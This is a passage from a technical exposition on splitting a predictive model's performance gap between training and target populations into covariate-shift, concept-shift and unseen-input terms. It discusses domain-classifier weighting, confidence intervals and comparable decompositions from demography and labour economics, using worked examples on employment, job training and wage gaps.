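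The three-term identity needs a weaker condition than strict overlap. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a single normally distributed input violates strict overlap unless P and Q agree exactly, because the density ratio becomes extreme in the tails. Overlap weights shrink towards zero in those tails, so the averages over S remain well behaved. However, Cai and colleagues base their confidence intervals on large-sample theory that assumes strict overlap, which is a strong assumption when there are many inputs.

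Sometimes overlap only looks poor. In a simulation in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025), treatment depended on one hidden variable that overlapped well between the groups, but the analyst saw only many sparse indicators of it, like the words in a text. The groups looked more separate in the indicators than in the hidden variable, and the weights became extreme. If the indicators add no information about treatment beyond the hidden variable, the true probability of treatment given the indicators cannot be more extreme than the probability given that variable. The apparent lack of overlap is then an estimation problem, and summarising the inputs before comparing the groups may recover overlap that a classifier on the raw columns misses.

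### Two measures that do without S

Chen and Xia keep all the inputs, including those that only one population has, by comparing nearby inputs. They use optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving probability the least total distance. The solution pairs training inputs with target inputs, mostly nearby ones. Covariate shift is the total distance moved, plus a small penalty that makes the pairing unique. Concept shift is the average distance between the outcome distributions at paired inputs. Old people in the target would be paired with the nearest training inputs, perhaps middle-aged people, so concept shift is still defined even though the training data contain no old people.

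The two quantities enter a bound on the target error:

$$\text{target error} \le \text{training error} + L_h L'_{\ell}\,(\text{covariate shift}) + L_{\ell}\,(\text{concept shift}).$$

The constants are Lipschitz constants. L_h is the most the model's prediction can change per unit of distance between inputs, and the other two limit how fast the loss changes with the prediction and with the outcome. The bound therefore relies on a smooth model. For example, a decision tree whose prediction jumps from 0 to 1 at some income has no finite L_h.

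Because the formula is an inequality, its terms are not shares of the loss gap, and they can be large even when the model's loss has barely changed. In Chen and Xia's tests, the bound mostly lay just above the actual error on an enzyme-stability task with 120 enzyme families as targets. It was much looser on PACS, a set of 9,991 images in several artistic styles, though it rose and fell with the error during training.

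The pairing also changes what concept shift means. If employment depends on age in the same way in both populations, the three-term method measures no concept shift. Pairing an old person with a middle-aged one still produces a difference, because people of those ages have different chances of having a job. Chen and Xia also prove that their estimator can be biased upwards when outcomes are noisy, because it compares single outcomes rather than whole distributions. If two populations are identical and 80% of people with a given record have jobs, two randomly chosen people with that record differ in employment 32% of the time, so the estimate would be near 0.32 even though the true shift is zero.

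Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, takes the opposite approach and makes no comparison outside the overlap. He pools equal numbers of examples from the two datasets and trains two classifiers to guess which dataset each example came from. One sees only X, and the other sees X and Y. The measure is the difference between their cross-entropies on fresh examples, where cross-entropy is a penalty for giving low probability to the right answer:

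$$D = CE(Z \mid X) - CE(Z \mid X, Y),$$

with Z denoting the dataset of origin. If Y|X is the same in both, knowing the outcome gives no further clue to the origin, and D is zero however much the inputs differ. In one test, Oda separated two sets of inputs without changing the relation between X and Y. A rival score, based on training a model on each dataset and testing it on the other, rose from 0.001 to 0.346, while D stayed within 0.002 of zero.

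At input values that only one dataset contains, X already determines the origin, so those values contribute nothing to D. D also cannot exceed ln 2 − I, where ln 2 is about 0.693 and I is the information that X alone gives about the origin. In the three-group example, I is about 0.25, so D could not exceed 0.44 even if the relation between age and employment had reversed completely. Oda therefore treats a small D as inconclusive when overlap is poor. Estimates of D also shrank towards zero as irrelevant input variables were added. With 6,000 examples per dataset and two informative variables, random forests recognised concept shift reliably with 128 variables in total but not with 256, where a stronger classifier was needed.

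D measures a difference between datasets and does not depend on a prediction model. It increases whether a change in Y|X raises or lowers a model's loss, so it cannot be used to decompose a loss gap. However, it can detect changes that the concept-shift term misses. For small changes in Y|X, D weights inputs in proportion to pq/(p+q), as S does, but it sums squared differences, so changes in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

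## Estimating the three terms from samples

The figures for the three age groups came from known frequencies and error rates. An analyst has only samples from P and Q, and none from S, so Cai and colleagues reweight the records from P and Q to make each set resemble S.

### The data

The method requires a fixed model f, labelled examples from P that were not used to fit f, and labelled examples from Q. The sample from Q can be too small to train a new model, because the method only averages f's losses over it. The mean losses of f on the samples from P and Q estimate two of the four averages, E_P[R_P] and E_Q[R_Q] respectively.

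An analyst with target inputs but no target outcomes can still estimate the covariate-shift term, because it compares two averages of R_P. The other two terms involve R_Q, so estimating them requires target outcomes.

### Weights from a domain classifier

The two averages over S take more work. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns the first into an average over P:

$$E_S[R_P(X)] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{s(x)}{p(x)}\,R_P(x) = E_P\!\left[\frac{s(X)}{p(X)}\,\ell(f(X),Y)\right].$$

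The last step replaces the conditional risk with the loss on each single record, since the records at a given x have R_P(x) as their average loss. The analyst therefore never has to estimate a risk curve, only the weight s/p. The same steps give a weight of s/q for target records. With the default S, proportional to pq/(p+q), the weights are

$$\frac{s(x)}{p(x)} \propto \frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad \frac{s(x)}{q(x)} \propto \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

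These fractions are also probabilities. Suppose someone pools equal numbers of records from P and Q and picks one at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a record with input x came from Q is

$$\Pr(\text{from } Q \mid x) = \frac{\tfrac12 q(x)}{\tfrac12 q(x)+\tfrac12 p(x)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Each training or target record is weighted by the probability that a record like it came from the other distribution. A domain classifier estimates this probability.

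In the three-group example the weights are as follows.

| | Young | Middle | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training record, q/(p+q) | 0.2 | 0.667 | no such records |
| Target record, p/(p+q) | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0 |

A training sample of 1,000 that matched the population exactly would have 800 young people with 80 errors and 200 middle-aged people with 60 errors. The weighted error rate is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 80 + 0.667 \times 60}{0.2 \times 800 + 0.667 \times 200} = \frac{56}{293.3} = 0.191.$$

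A matching target sample has 30 errors among 200 young people, 140 among 400 middle-aged people and 240 among 400 old people. Its weighted error rate is (0.8 × 30 + 0.333 × 140)/293.3, or 0.241. Both results agree with the averages calculated earlier from the shares under S. The 240 errors on old people have zero weight here and count only in the unweighted target mean.

The weight on a training record is r/(1+r), where r = q/p is the usual ratio, so it is always below 1. If an input is 999 times as common in the target as in training, ordinary reweighting multiplies that record's loss by 999, while this method multiplies it by 0.999. The bound also limits the effect of classifier errors. If the true probability that a record came from Q is 0.99 and the classifier estimates 0.999, the implied ratio rises from 99 to 999, but the bounded weight rises by less than 1%.

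### Unequal sample sizes

Target records are often scarcer than training records, and a classifier trained on an unequal pool learns a different probability. If a share α of the pool comes from Q, it learns

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\alpha q(x)}{\alpha q(x) + (1-\alpha)p(x)}.$$

With nine training records for every target record, α is 0.1, and π is only 0.027 for the young and 0.182 for the middle-aged. Cai and colleagues undo the effect of sample size with the weights

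$$w_P = \frac{\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}, \qquad w_Q = \frac{1-\pi}{(1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

Substituting the formula for π gives w_P = [q/(p+q)]/(1 − α) and w_Q = [p/(p+q)]/α. The constants 1 − α and α cancel when the analyst divides by the sum of the weights. In the example, w_P is 0.222 for the young and 0.741 for the middle-aged, which is the same ratio as their values of q/(p+q), 0.2 and 0.667.

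Using π and 1 − π directly, without the correction, gives the variance-minimising S instead of the default one and makes the terms depend on the sample sizes.

### The algorithm

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Average the model's loss over the held-out training records and, separately, over the target records.
2. Compute α, the share of target records in the pool.
3. Train a domain classifier on X to estimate π(x), leaving the outcomes out.
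4. Convert its probabilities into w_P for training records and w_Q for target records.
5. Compute the weighted average loss in each sample, dividing by the sum of the weights. These are the estimates of E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].
6. Put the four averages in order, from E_P[R_P] through the two averages over S to E_Q[R_Q], and subtract each from the next.

Step 3 can use any classifier that outputs probabilities. Cai and colleagues use logistic loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The true π minimises the expected loss, and the fitted probabilities stay between 0 and 1, which squared loss does not guarantee.

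The classifier should not score records that it was trained on. A flexible classifier can memorise where each record came from, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 and makes the two populations look more separate than they are. Cross-fitting avoids this without wasting data, by dividing the pool into K parts, or folds, and scoring each fold with a classifier trained on the others. In the census tests, Cai and colleagues pooled the held-out training-distribution data with all the target data and split the pool into three folds.

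Records are often related, as when several people come from one household, and researchers sometimes design folds that keep related records together. Hejazi (2026), in *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units*, proves that this is typically unnecessary for removing bias, and that folds drawn as if the records were independent usually work as well. Correlation still affects confidence intervals, because 1,000 related records carry less information than 1,000 independent ones.

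### What the limit theorem says

Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the estimates are asymptotically normal. If n is the total number of records and θ̂ the estimate of E_S[R_Q], then

$$\sqrt{n}\,\bigl(\hat\theta - E_S[R_Q]\bigr) \to N(0, V)$$

for some variance V. The same holds for E_S[R_P] and for each of the three terms. In practice, this means that the errors follow a bell curve in large samples and that four times as many records halve their typical size.

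The estimates reach this rate even if the classifier inside them learns more slowly, with an error that shrinks only slightly faster than n to the power −1/4. At that rate, halving the error takes about 16 times as many records. The proof splits the effect of the classifier's error on θ̂ into a part that depends on the square of the error and a part proportional to the error. The first part becomes negligible because the squared error shrinks faster than n to the power −1/2. The second part is an average over many inputs, so random errors, too high at one input and too low at another, largely cancel, but systematic errors do not.

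For this reason, the theorem requires undersmoothing, which means letting the classifier follow the data more closely than would be best for predicting where records came from. The proof uses kernel smoothing, which estimates π(x) as the share of target records among those near x. Widening the neighbourhood makes the estimate steadier but blurs real differences. The best width for predicting origin balances these two errors, but it leaves too much blur for the averages over S. Ordinary tuning aims for the best predictions, so it is likely to smooth too much. Cai and colleagues recommend mild undersmoothing with any classifier, but say that reliable automatic ways to choose the settings are not well known.

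With too much smoothing, the two reweighted samples keep some of their original difference in inputs, and the effect of that difference is counted as concept shift. In the extreme case, the classifier gives every record the same probability, and all the weights are equal. The estimates of E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q] then equal those of E_P[R_P] and E_Q[R_Q], respectively, so the method attributes the whole gap to concept shift. In the three-group example, the concept-shift term would be 0.27 instead of 0.05.

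The theorem also assumes strict overlap, so π(x) must stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. This excludes strictly unseen examples. An old person in the three-group example could only have come from the target, so π is exactly 1. In one of Cai and colleagues' demonstrations, the training data stop at age 25, so π is also 1 for everyone older. The identity still holds, and the formula correctly gives these people zero weight, but the proof of normality does not cover the estimates. An analyst who knew the cut-off could set the weights beyond it to zero by hand and fit the classifier to the remaining records. This seems reasonable, but the theorem does not cover it either.

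The theorem has further conditions that limit how directly it applies to real data. The inputs must lie in a bounded region where their density never approaches zero, which rules out normally distributed inputs. The loss must have a finite fourth moment and a bounded average at each input, which is always true of error rates. The kernel's order must also exceed the number of inputs. Such kernels reduce blur only if π is very smooth, so the theorem offers little direct assurance for a dataset with dozens of columns. The census tests used a random forest as the domain classifier, which the proof does not cover. Cai and colleagues point to similar theorems for other estimators and for cross-fitting, so the result is best taken as a guide to what a good classifier can achieve.

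### Whether a better estimator exists

Cai and colleagues also argue that their estimator is efficient, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples unless it makes further assumptions. They calculate its influence function, which describes how much each record moves the estimate, and show that it matches the influence function of the best possible estimator. They derive the second function with a shortcut that treats the inputs as discrete, and they describe the argument as heuristic.

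Efficiency in large samples leaves room for improvement in small ones. Newey and Robins (2017) compared cross-fitted plug-in estimators, which insert a fitted function into a formula as DISDE does, with doubly robust ones, which use a second fitted function to offset errors in the first. The error that remains on top of the normal approximation is larger for the plug-in kind. One of the quantities they studied, the expected conditional covariance, has a direct link to the concept-shift term. If T is 1 for target records and 0 for training records, L is the loss, and the samples are of equal size, then

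$$E_S[R_Q - R_P] = \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(T, L \mid X)]}{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid X)]}.$$

A doubly robust version would also need a model of the average loss at each input, which is hard to fit when labelled target data are scarce.

### Confidence intervals

With few target records, the sampling error in a term can be larger than the term itself. In the three-group example, the true value of the concept-shift term is 0.05. With 1,000 records from each population, the standard error of its estimate would be about 0.024. With 1,000 training records but only 100 target records, the standard error would be about 0.06, and the estimate could easily have the wrong sign.

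The half-sample bootstrap is one way to measure this uncertainty. The analyst draws half of the records at random without replacement, repeats the whole estimation, and does this several hundred times. The spread of the results around the full-sample estimate approximates the spread of that estimate around the truth. The fraction has to be one half for the scale to come out right. If single records have variance v, the mean of a half-sample varies around the mean of the full sample with variance

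$$\frac{v}{n/2} - \frac{v}{n} = \frac{v}{n},$$

which is the variance of the full-sample mean itself. Yadlowsky, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, proved that the procedure needs only asymptotic linearity, the property that an estimate behaves in large samples like an average with one contribution per record. The limit theorem for DISDE establishes that property, so the half-sample bootstrap is valid under the same conditions.

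The ordinary bootstrap draws n records with replacement. Cai and colleagues only conjecture that it is valid here, but they recommend it for routine use because it is simple and its resamples are full-sized. They point to the census data, where its standard errors were close to those of the half-sample version.

Tang and Westling (2024), in *Consistency of the bootstrap for asymptotically linear estimators based on machine learning*, give general conditions under which the ordinary bootstrap works for estimators that contain a machine-learned function. They also describe a problem that affects DISDE, although they do not discuss DISDE itself. Because the bootstrap draws with replacement, copies of one record can land in both the training and the testing folds. With three folds, about half of the records in a bootstrap sample have a copy in the folds used to train the classifier that scores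 them, which defeats the purpose of cross-fitting. Keeping all copies of a record in the same fold would prevent this. Tang and Westling discuss other remedies, such as fixing the tuning settings at the values chosen on the original data, or adding a little random noise to make every record distinct. The half-sample bootstrap avoids the problem because it never draws a record twice.

An analyst must also decide what to refit in each resample. In the census tests, Cai and colleagues refitted both the employment model and the domain classifier, so their intervals include the variation from retraining the employment model. With satellite images, they kept the prediction model fixed and refitted only the domain classifier. Keeping the prediction model fixed suits questions about a particular model already in use.

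### Checking the domain classifier

Errors in the classifier move loss from one term to another without changing the total, so the analyst has to check the classifier itself. Cai and colleagues recommend applying the checks normally used for propensity scores, which play the same role in causal inference.

A classifier is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed shares. For example, about 30% of the records given a probability near 0.3 should come from the target. Li and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with observed shares within each tenth of the score distribution and adjusting the predictions where they disagree. A quicker check is whether the average prediction over the pool is close to α. *WhyShift*, a software package from Tsinghua University and Columbia University that includes DISDE, can draw the calibration curve. However, a classifier that gives every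 record the probability α passes both tests while attributing the whole gap to concept shift.

A balance check would reveal it. If both reweighted samples represent S, their inputs should have the same distribution. In the three-group example, young people make up 54.5% of the total weight in each sample. With equal weights, they would make up 80% of one sample and 20% of the other.

Balanced averages can be misleading when the classifier is a logistic regression. Li and colleagues prove that overlap weights from such a model exactly balance the mean of every input in it, even if the model is wrong. This holds for the records used to fit the model, before any correction for unequal sample sizes, and is only approximate with cross-fitting. The analyst should therefore also compare spreads and combinations of inputs, such as the share of young people who are married. *Propensity Score Weighting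 for Causal Subgroup Analysis* (2020) extends the exact balance to chosen subgroups by adding products of inputs and subgroup indicators to the model. According to the same paper, adding ever more of these terms drives the probabilities to 0 and 1 and inflates the variance.

The last check is the effective sample size, calculated with Kish's formula. In the three-group example, it is about 712 for 1,000 training records and about 499 for 1,000 target records, mainly because 400 of the target records have zero weight.

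### Where the method does not apply

DISDE compares two distributions at a time. An analyst with several target states can run it once for each, but every pair has its own shared distribution S. A larger concept-shift term for one state may therefore come from a different S rather than a larger change in Y|X.

Like the F1-score, the worst-group loss (the highest average loss in any of several groups) cannot be split with this method. The worst group may differ between P and Q, and the reweighted averages do not track that change. If the analyst fixes one group in advance, its average loss is an ordinary expected loss, so the method can split the gap within that group, though with fewer records.

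## Other ways to split the same gap

Demographers were dividing differences between averages into parts long before anyone did so for predictive models. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for doing this with rates, such as the death rates of two populations. One population can have a higher death rate because more of its members are old, or because people of the same age die more often. With prediction errors in place of deaths, the same arithmetic splits a loss gap into covariate shift and concept shift, without a shared distribution or a third term.

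### Two terms and the order of change

A two-term split changes the mix of inputs and the outcomes one after the other. Changing the mix first gives

$$E_Q[R_Q] - E_P[R_P] = \sum_x (q-p)\,R_P + \sum_x q\,(R_Q - R_P),$$

and changing the outcomes first gives

$$E_Q[R_Q] - E_P[R_P] = \sum_x (q-p)\,R_Q + \sum_x p\,(R_Q - R_P).$$

In both lines the first sum is covariate shift and the second is concept shift. The lines correspond to the three-term identity with S equal to Q and to P, respectively. Their covariate-shift terms differ by

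$$\sum_x (q-p)(R_Q - R_P),$$

which is called the interaction. It is large when the inputs that become more common are also the ones where the model's risk changes most.

The training data in the three-group example contain no old people, so the split can be computed only in the outcomes-first order, which gives 0.22 for covariate shift and 0.05 for concept shift. If the training data had included a few old people, too few to change the shares, and the model's error on them had been 0.30, the split could be computed in either order.

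| Order | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Outcomes first | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Average of the two | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Concept shift is the larger part of the gap in one row and less than a fifth of it in another, and nothing in the data supports choosing one row over the other. The three-term split would stay at about 0.051, 0.050 and 0.169, because a group that is nearly absent from the training data has almost no weight in S.

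Kitagawa's two-component formula takes the average. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set it out in a form that translates directly into the notation used here:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_x (q-p)\,\frac{R_P+R_Q}{2} + \sum_x \frac{p+q}{2}\,(R_Q-R_P).$$

Kitagawa also described a version that reports the interaction separately, which would give 0.12 for the mix, 0.05 for the outcomes and 0.10 for the interaction. Both versions need only each group's share and rate, so an analyst could split an error gap using two published tables, without access to individual records.

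In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, working independently of each other and unaware of Kitagawa's paper, developed a similar split for wage gaps. They fitted a linear regression of wages on characteristics in each group. With x̄ for a group's average characteristics and b for its fitted coefficients, the split is

$$\bar{x}_Q b_Q - \bar{x}_P b_P = (\bar{x}_Q - \bar{x}_P)\,b^* + \bar{x}_Q(b_Q - b^*) + \bar{x}_P(b^* - b_P).$$

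The analyst must choose the reference coefficients b\*. Setting them to b_P changes the mix first, and setting them to b_Q changes the outcomes first. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that using the average of the two gives the same result as Kitagawa's method if the outcome is binary, every characteristic is categorical and the regression is ordinary least squares. An error rate compared across age groups meets these conditions.

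If the characteristics are numerical, a regression also produces an answer where the groups don't overlap, by extending the fitted line. Suppose the age groups are numbered 1, 2 and 3. A line through the training error rates of 0.10 and 0.30 reaches 0.50 for old people, and the mix-first order then gives 0.20 for covariate shift and 0.07 for concept shift. Both figures depend on the assumption that error rises in a straight line with age.

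Two-source splits are still appearing in new forms. Prati and Ribeiro de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, monitor classifiers on continuous streams of data and use the factorisation behind label shift, which starts from the frequency of each class. If π is the share of positive cases, accuracy is π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity, where recall is the accuracy on positive cases and specificity the accuracy on negative ones. A first-order expansion then gives

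$$\Delta\text{accuracy} \approx (\text{recall} - \text{specificity})\,\Delta\pi + \pi\,\Delta\text{recall} + (1-\pi)\,\Delta\text{specificity}.$$

The same calculus works for the F1-score, which DISDE cannot split, but the parts add up only approximately because the expansion drops the interaction. In the paper's tests, an alarm based on this split raised excess false alarms when only the class frequencies had changed, while a detector that tracked recall and specificity directly, with a separate memory for each class, did not.

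### Averaging over every order

With more than two changes, there are more orders in which to make them. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) examines which of several causal mechanisms altered a distribution, such as that of a retailer's stock. Replacing the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time gives each a contribution, but the size of that contribution depends on which mechanisms were replaced before it.

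They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. Each player's share is the amount the payoff rises when they join, averaged over all possible orders of joining. It is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who always contribute equally receive equal shares, a player who never contributes receives nothing, and the shares from two games add up when the games are combined.

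*Why did the Model Fail?* applies this rule to a loss gap. The analyst supplies a causal graph, which shows which variables directly influence which others. The joint distribution then factors into one mechanism per variable, which is that variable's distribution given its direct causes. Each mechanism can be in its training or target version. The method estimates the model's loss under every combination of versions by reweighting the training examples. It then averages each mechanism's contribution over the orders in which the mechanisms can be switched from training to target. With n mechanisms there are 2ⁿ combinations, so large graphs require an approximation.

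If the graph contains only X and Y, with X causing Y, there are two orders, and the Shapley value reduces to Kitagawa's average. For the table above, it would attribute 0.17 to covariate shift and 0.10 to concept shift. DISDE treats X as a whole, but Shapley attribution with a finer graph can divide the gap among individual variables, as can the method in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024).

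Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, but the average can be hard to interpret. *Why did the Model Fail?* works out the attributions for a case in which Y is θX plus noise and the model predicts φX, with squared error as the loss. X keeps the same variance σ² while its mean moves from μ₁ to μ₂, and θ changes from θ₁ to θ₂:

$$\text{covariate shift} = \tfrac12(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)\left[(\theta_2-\phi)^2+(\theta_1-\phi)^2\right],$$

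$$\text{concept shift} = \left(\sigma^2+\tfrac12\mu_1^2+\tfrac12\mu_2^2\right)\left[(\theta_2-\phi)^2-(\theta_1-\phi)^2\right].$$

In an example with σ = 1, the mean moves from 0 to 2 and θ from 1 to 2, and the model has φ = 1, the best possible value for the training data. The loss rises by 5, of which 2 goes to covariate shift and 3 to concept shift. Covariate shift alone would not have raised the loss, because the model is equally accurate at every x as long as outcomes follow P. The 2 is half of the interaction between the two shifts, which is 4. The paper counts it as an advantage that the covariate-shift share depends on θ₂, since the two shifts can compound each other. This split describes the gap fairly but is a poor guide to repairs. Reweighting the training data would not reduce the loss here, because the refitted line would be the same.

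The shares also depend on how finely the graph divides the data. If a loss of 0.30 appears only when every mechanism has changed, two mechanisms receive 0.15 each. Splitting the inputs into two variables gives three mechanisms with 0.10 each, so the share of concept shift falls by a third even though the data are the same.

The method has to assume that the target's support lies within the training support, which is a stricter requirement than DISDE's. With two mechanisms, one of the two orders changes the mix of inputs first, so the average over orders needs R_P at every target input. Where the assumption barely holds, the share attributed to each mechanism can depend on the outcomes of a few heavily weighted people.

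In one test of the method, the researchers trained a model on records from four Midwestern hospitals to predict deaths in intensive care, then applied it to patients from four hospitals in the southern United States. They deliberately removed older patients from the training data and used only 250 southern records. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. When the researchers added older Midwestern patients to the training data and refitted the model, its score on southern patients improved by 10.8% and the gap shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the pooled data or on the southern records alone. The test shows that the method can find a cause the researchers had planted, but not that 29.5% was the right share, because the true share is unknown.

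### Non-overlap in the evaluation of job training

Labour economists encountered the problem of support when they asked whether they could evaluate a training programme without an experiment. The usual substitute is to compare trainees with eligible people who did not enrol. Ichimura, Heckman and colleagues (1998), in *Characterizing Selection Bias Using Experimental Data*, measured how wrong such comparisons can be. They compared eligible non-participants with the control group of a randomised trial, who had applied for training but did not receive it. Neither group received training, so any difference in their earnings is bias.

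Lecture slides with the same title by Heckman, Smith and colleagues (2023) give the formulas and the main results. In the notation used here, P stands for the non-participants and Q for the controls, R is average earnings instead of average loss, and C is the common support:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_{x \notin C} q R_Q - \sum_{x \notin C} p R_P}_{\text{non-overlap}} + \underbrace{\sum_{x \in C} (q-p) R_P}_{\text{different mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_{x \in C} q\,(R_Q - R_P)}_{\text{different outcomes}}.$$

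The main sample had 508 men from the control group and 388 non-participants, from four American cities. The economists compared them by their estimated probability of joining the programme, which condenses many characteristics into one number. Over the following 18 months, the controls earned on average 342 dollars a month less than the non-participants. Non-overlap contributed +218 dollars to this gap, the different mix −584 and different outcomes +23, which sum to −343 because of rounding.

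So almost all of the bias came from comparing different kinds of people. Different earnings among comparable people contributed only 23 dollars, but that figure is averaged over all the controls, and only about 60% of them were in the overlap. For those, the average difference was 38 dollars a month, which is 87% of the programme's estimated effect of 44 dollars. A small component of the gap can therefore still be large enough to ruin the estimate of the programme's effect. The 38 dollars has a standard error of 63, though, so the true difference could be zero.

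The last component grew when the economists drew the two groups from different cities. They compared controls from Jersey City and Providence with non-participants from Corpus Christi and Fort Wayne, again within the overlap. The average difference was −216 dollars a month, whereas the same matching method gave +47 dollars when both groups came from all four cities. Men with similar measured characteristics earn different amounts in different labour markets.

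The non-overlap component is a difference between totals, not averages, which makes it easy to misread. In the three-group example, with loss in place of earnings, the formula gives 0.24 for non-overlap, zero for the mix and 0.03 for the outcomes. The 0.24 is the whole contribution of old people to the target's error rate, including the errors the model would have made even if they had been as easy to predict as everyone else. If the model's error were 0.20 in every group of both populations, there would be no gap, yet the formula would give 0.08 for non-overlap and −0.08 for the mix. The large components with opposite signs in the earnings data may partly reflect this accounting.

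### Ñopo's four-part split of wage gaps

Ñopo (2008), in *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps*, avoids this problem by comparing averages at every step. Let P_C and Q_C be P and Q restricted to the common support and rescaled to add up to one. The gap is then the sum of four parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{inputs only } P \text{ has:}\quad & E_{P_C}[R_P] - E_P[R_P] \\
\text{mix within the overlap:}\quad & E_{Q_C}[R_P] - E_{P_C}[R_P] \\
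\text{outcomes within the overlap:}\quad & E_{Q_C}[R_Q - R_P] \\
\text{inputs only } Q \text{ has:}\quad & E_Q[R_Q] - E_{Q_C}[R_Q]
\end{aligned}$$

This is a telescoping sum, like the one behind DISDE. It is the three-term identity with S equal to Q_C and the covariate-shift term split in two. In the three-group example, the parts are 0, 0.093, 0.050 and 0.127. The last part is smaller than DISDE's unseen-example term of 0.169, partly because it covers only people who are strictly unseen. The growth of the middle-aged group within the overlap counts here entirely as a change of mix.

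For wage gaps, P is the distribution for men and Q is the distribution for women. *The Gender Wage Gap in Peru 1986-2000* (Ñopo, 2004), an earlier application, used survey data on workers in Lima. Men earned on average 45% more per hour than women. For 30% of the women, the sample contained no man with the same age, education, marital status and migration history, and 23% of the men had no female counterpart. These unmatched men earned considerably more than other men. Among comparable workers, men's hourly pay exceeded women's by 28% of the average female wage, with a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. This remaining difference could come from discrimination or from characteristics that the survey didn't record. A regression over all workers would have estimated pay for women with the unmatched men's characteristics, although the sample contained no such women.

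The method's weakness is its sharp line between people with and without a match. If the training data in the three-group example contained a single old person, all old people in the target would have a match, and the estimate of R_P(old) would come from that one record. Concept shift would then be close to 0.27 or −0.13, the two extremes calculated earlier, depending on whether the model was right about that person. DISDE avoids such jumps because a group's weight in S grows gradually with its share of the training data.

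German wage data show how much the matching rule can matter. In *nopo*, which presents software for Ñopo's method, Sprengholz and Hamjediers (2023) compared 2,905 immigrant women with 6,049 native men. The women earned 8.38 euros an hour less. Exact matching required the same category for age, marital status, education, work experience, occupation and part-time work. Distance matching also accepted people who were similar.

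| Part of the gap, in euros an hour | Exact matching | Distance matching |
|---|---|---|
| Men without a match | +0.77 | 0 |
| Different mix within the overlap | −5.06 | −4.43 |
| Different pay within the overlap | −2.41 | −3.96 |
| Women without a match | −1.69 | 0 |
| Share of men and women with a match | 51% and 48% | 100% and 100% |

About half of each group lies outside the overlap with exact matching, and nobody does with distance matching. Switching from exact to distance matching also raises the pay difference that characteristics don't explain by more than half. Sprengholz and Hamjediers warn that exact matching on many characteristics risks attributing too much to non-overlap, because each added characteristic leaves fewer people in a finite sample with an exact counterpart. Looser matching risks attributing too little, because it treats differences in characteristics as differences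 in pay.

The method also doesn't remove the choice of order. It compares pay using the women's mix of characteristics, but it could equally use the men's. With exact matching, switching to the men's mix raises the unexplained part from 29% of the gap to 44%. The two non-overlap parts stay the same size because the choice affects only people within the overlap.

### Measuring the shift without a model's loss

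*OoD-Bench* (2021) also separates the region where two distributions overlap from the region where they do not, but it leaves the prediction model out. It is a benchmark for methods that aim to make image classifiers work on out-of-distribution data, that is, data unlike their training data. It places each dataset on two scales. Diversity shift measures the probability on features z that only one distribution produces, and correlation shift measures how far the labels differ at features that both produce:

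$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac12 \int_{pq=0} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12 \int_{pq\neq 0} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The definition uses features that do not cause the label, such as the background of a photograph. In practice, a neural network learns features that reveal which dataset an image came from, and the densities p and q are estimates based on those features.

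If age group stood in for z in the three-group example, diversity shift would be 0.20, half the share of old people in the target. If the model makes a single prediction for each age group, so that a change of 0.05 in its error means a change of 0.05 in the employment rate, correlation shift would be 0.034. Neither number depends on how well the model does on old people, so diversity shift would be the same whether the model predicted them perfectly or always got them wrong.

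Neither scale measures changes in the mix of familiar inputs. If old people were absent from both populations and the share of young people fell from 80% to 20%, diversity shift would be zero. By the formula, a covariate shift between distributions with the same support produces no diversity shift, although *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which still uses the distinction, describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. Neither scale corresponds to DISDE's covariate-shift term.

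According to *OoD-Bench*, most existing datasets show mainly one kind of shift. PACS, a collection of images in several artistic styles, scored 0.81 for diversity and 0.00 for correlation. Colored MNIST scored 0.00 for diversity and 0.55 for correlation. Its handwritten digits are red or green, and the link between colour and digit differs between training and test data. Most of the training methods did not work equally well on the two groups of datasets, so a method chosen on one kind of shift may work less well on the other.

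The estimates can be unstable because it is difficult to tell from finite data where a density is zero. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 with an error of 0.80, although the true value cannot exceed 1.

The table sets these methods beside DISDE.

| Method | Number of terms | Inputs that only one population has | Dependence on order | Information required |
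|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitagawa | 2, or 3 with the interaction | At least one order is undefined | Yes, unless the analyst takes the average | Share and rate of each group |
| Oaxaca–Blinder | 2, or 3 with the interaction | The regression extrapolates | Yes, through the reference coefficients | Average characteristics and a regression for each group |
| Shapley attribution, *Why did the Model Fail?* | One per mechanism | Assumes that the target has none | Averages over all orders | Causal graph and labelled data from both |
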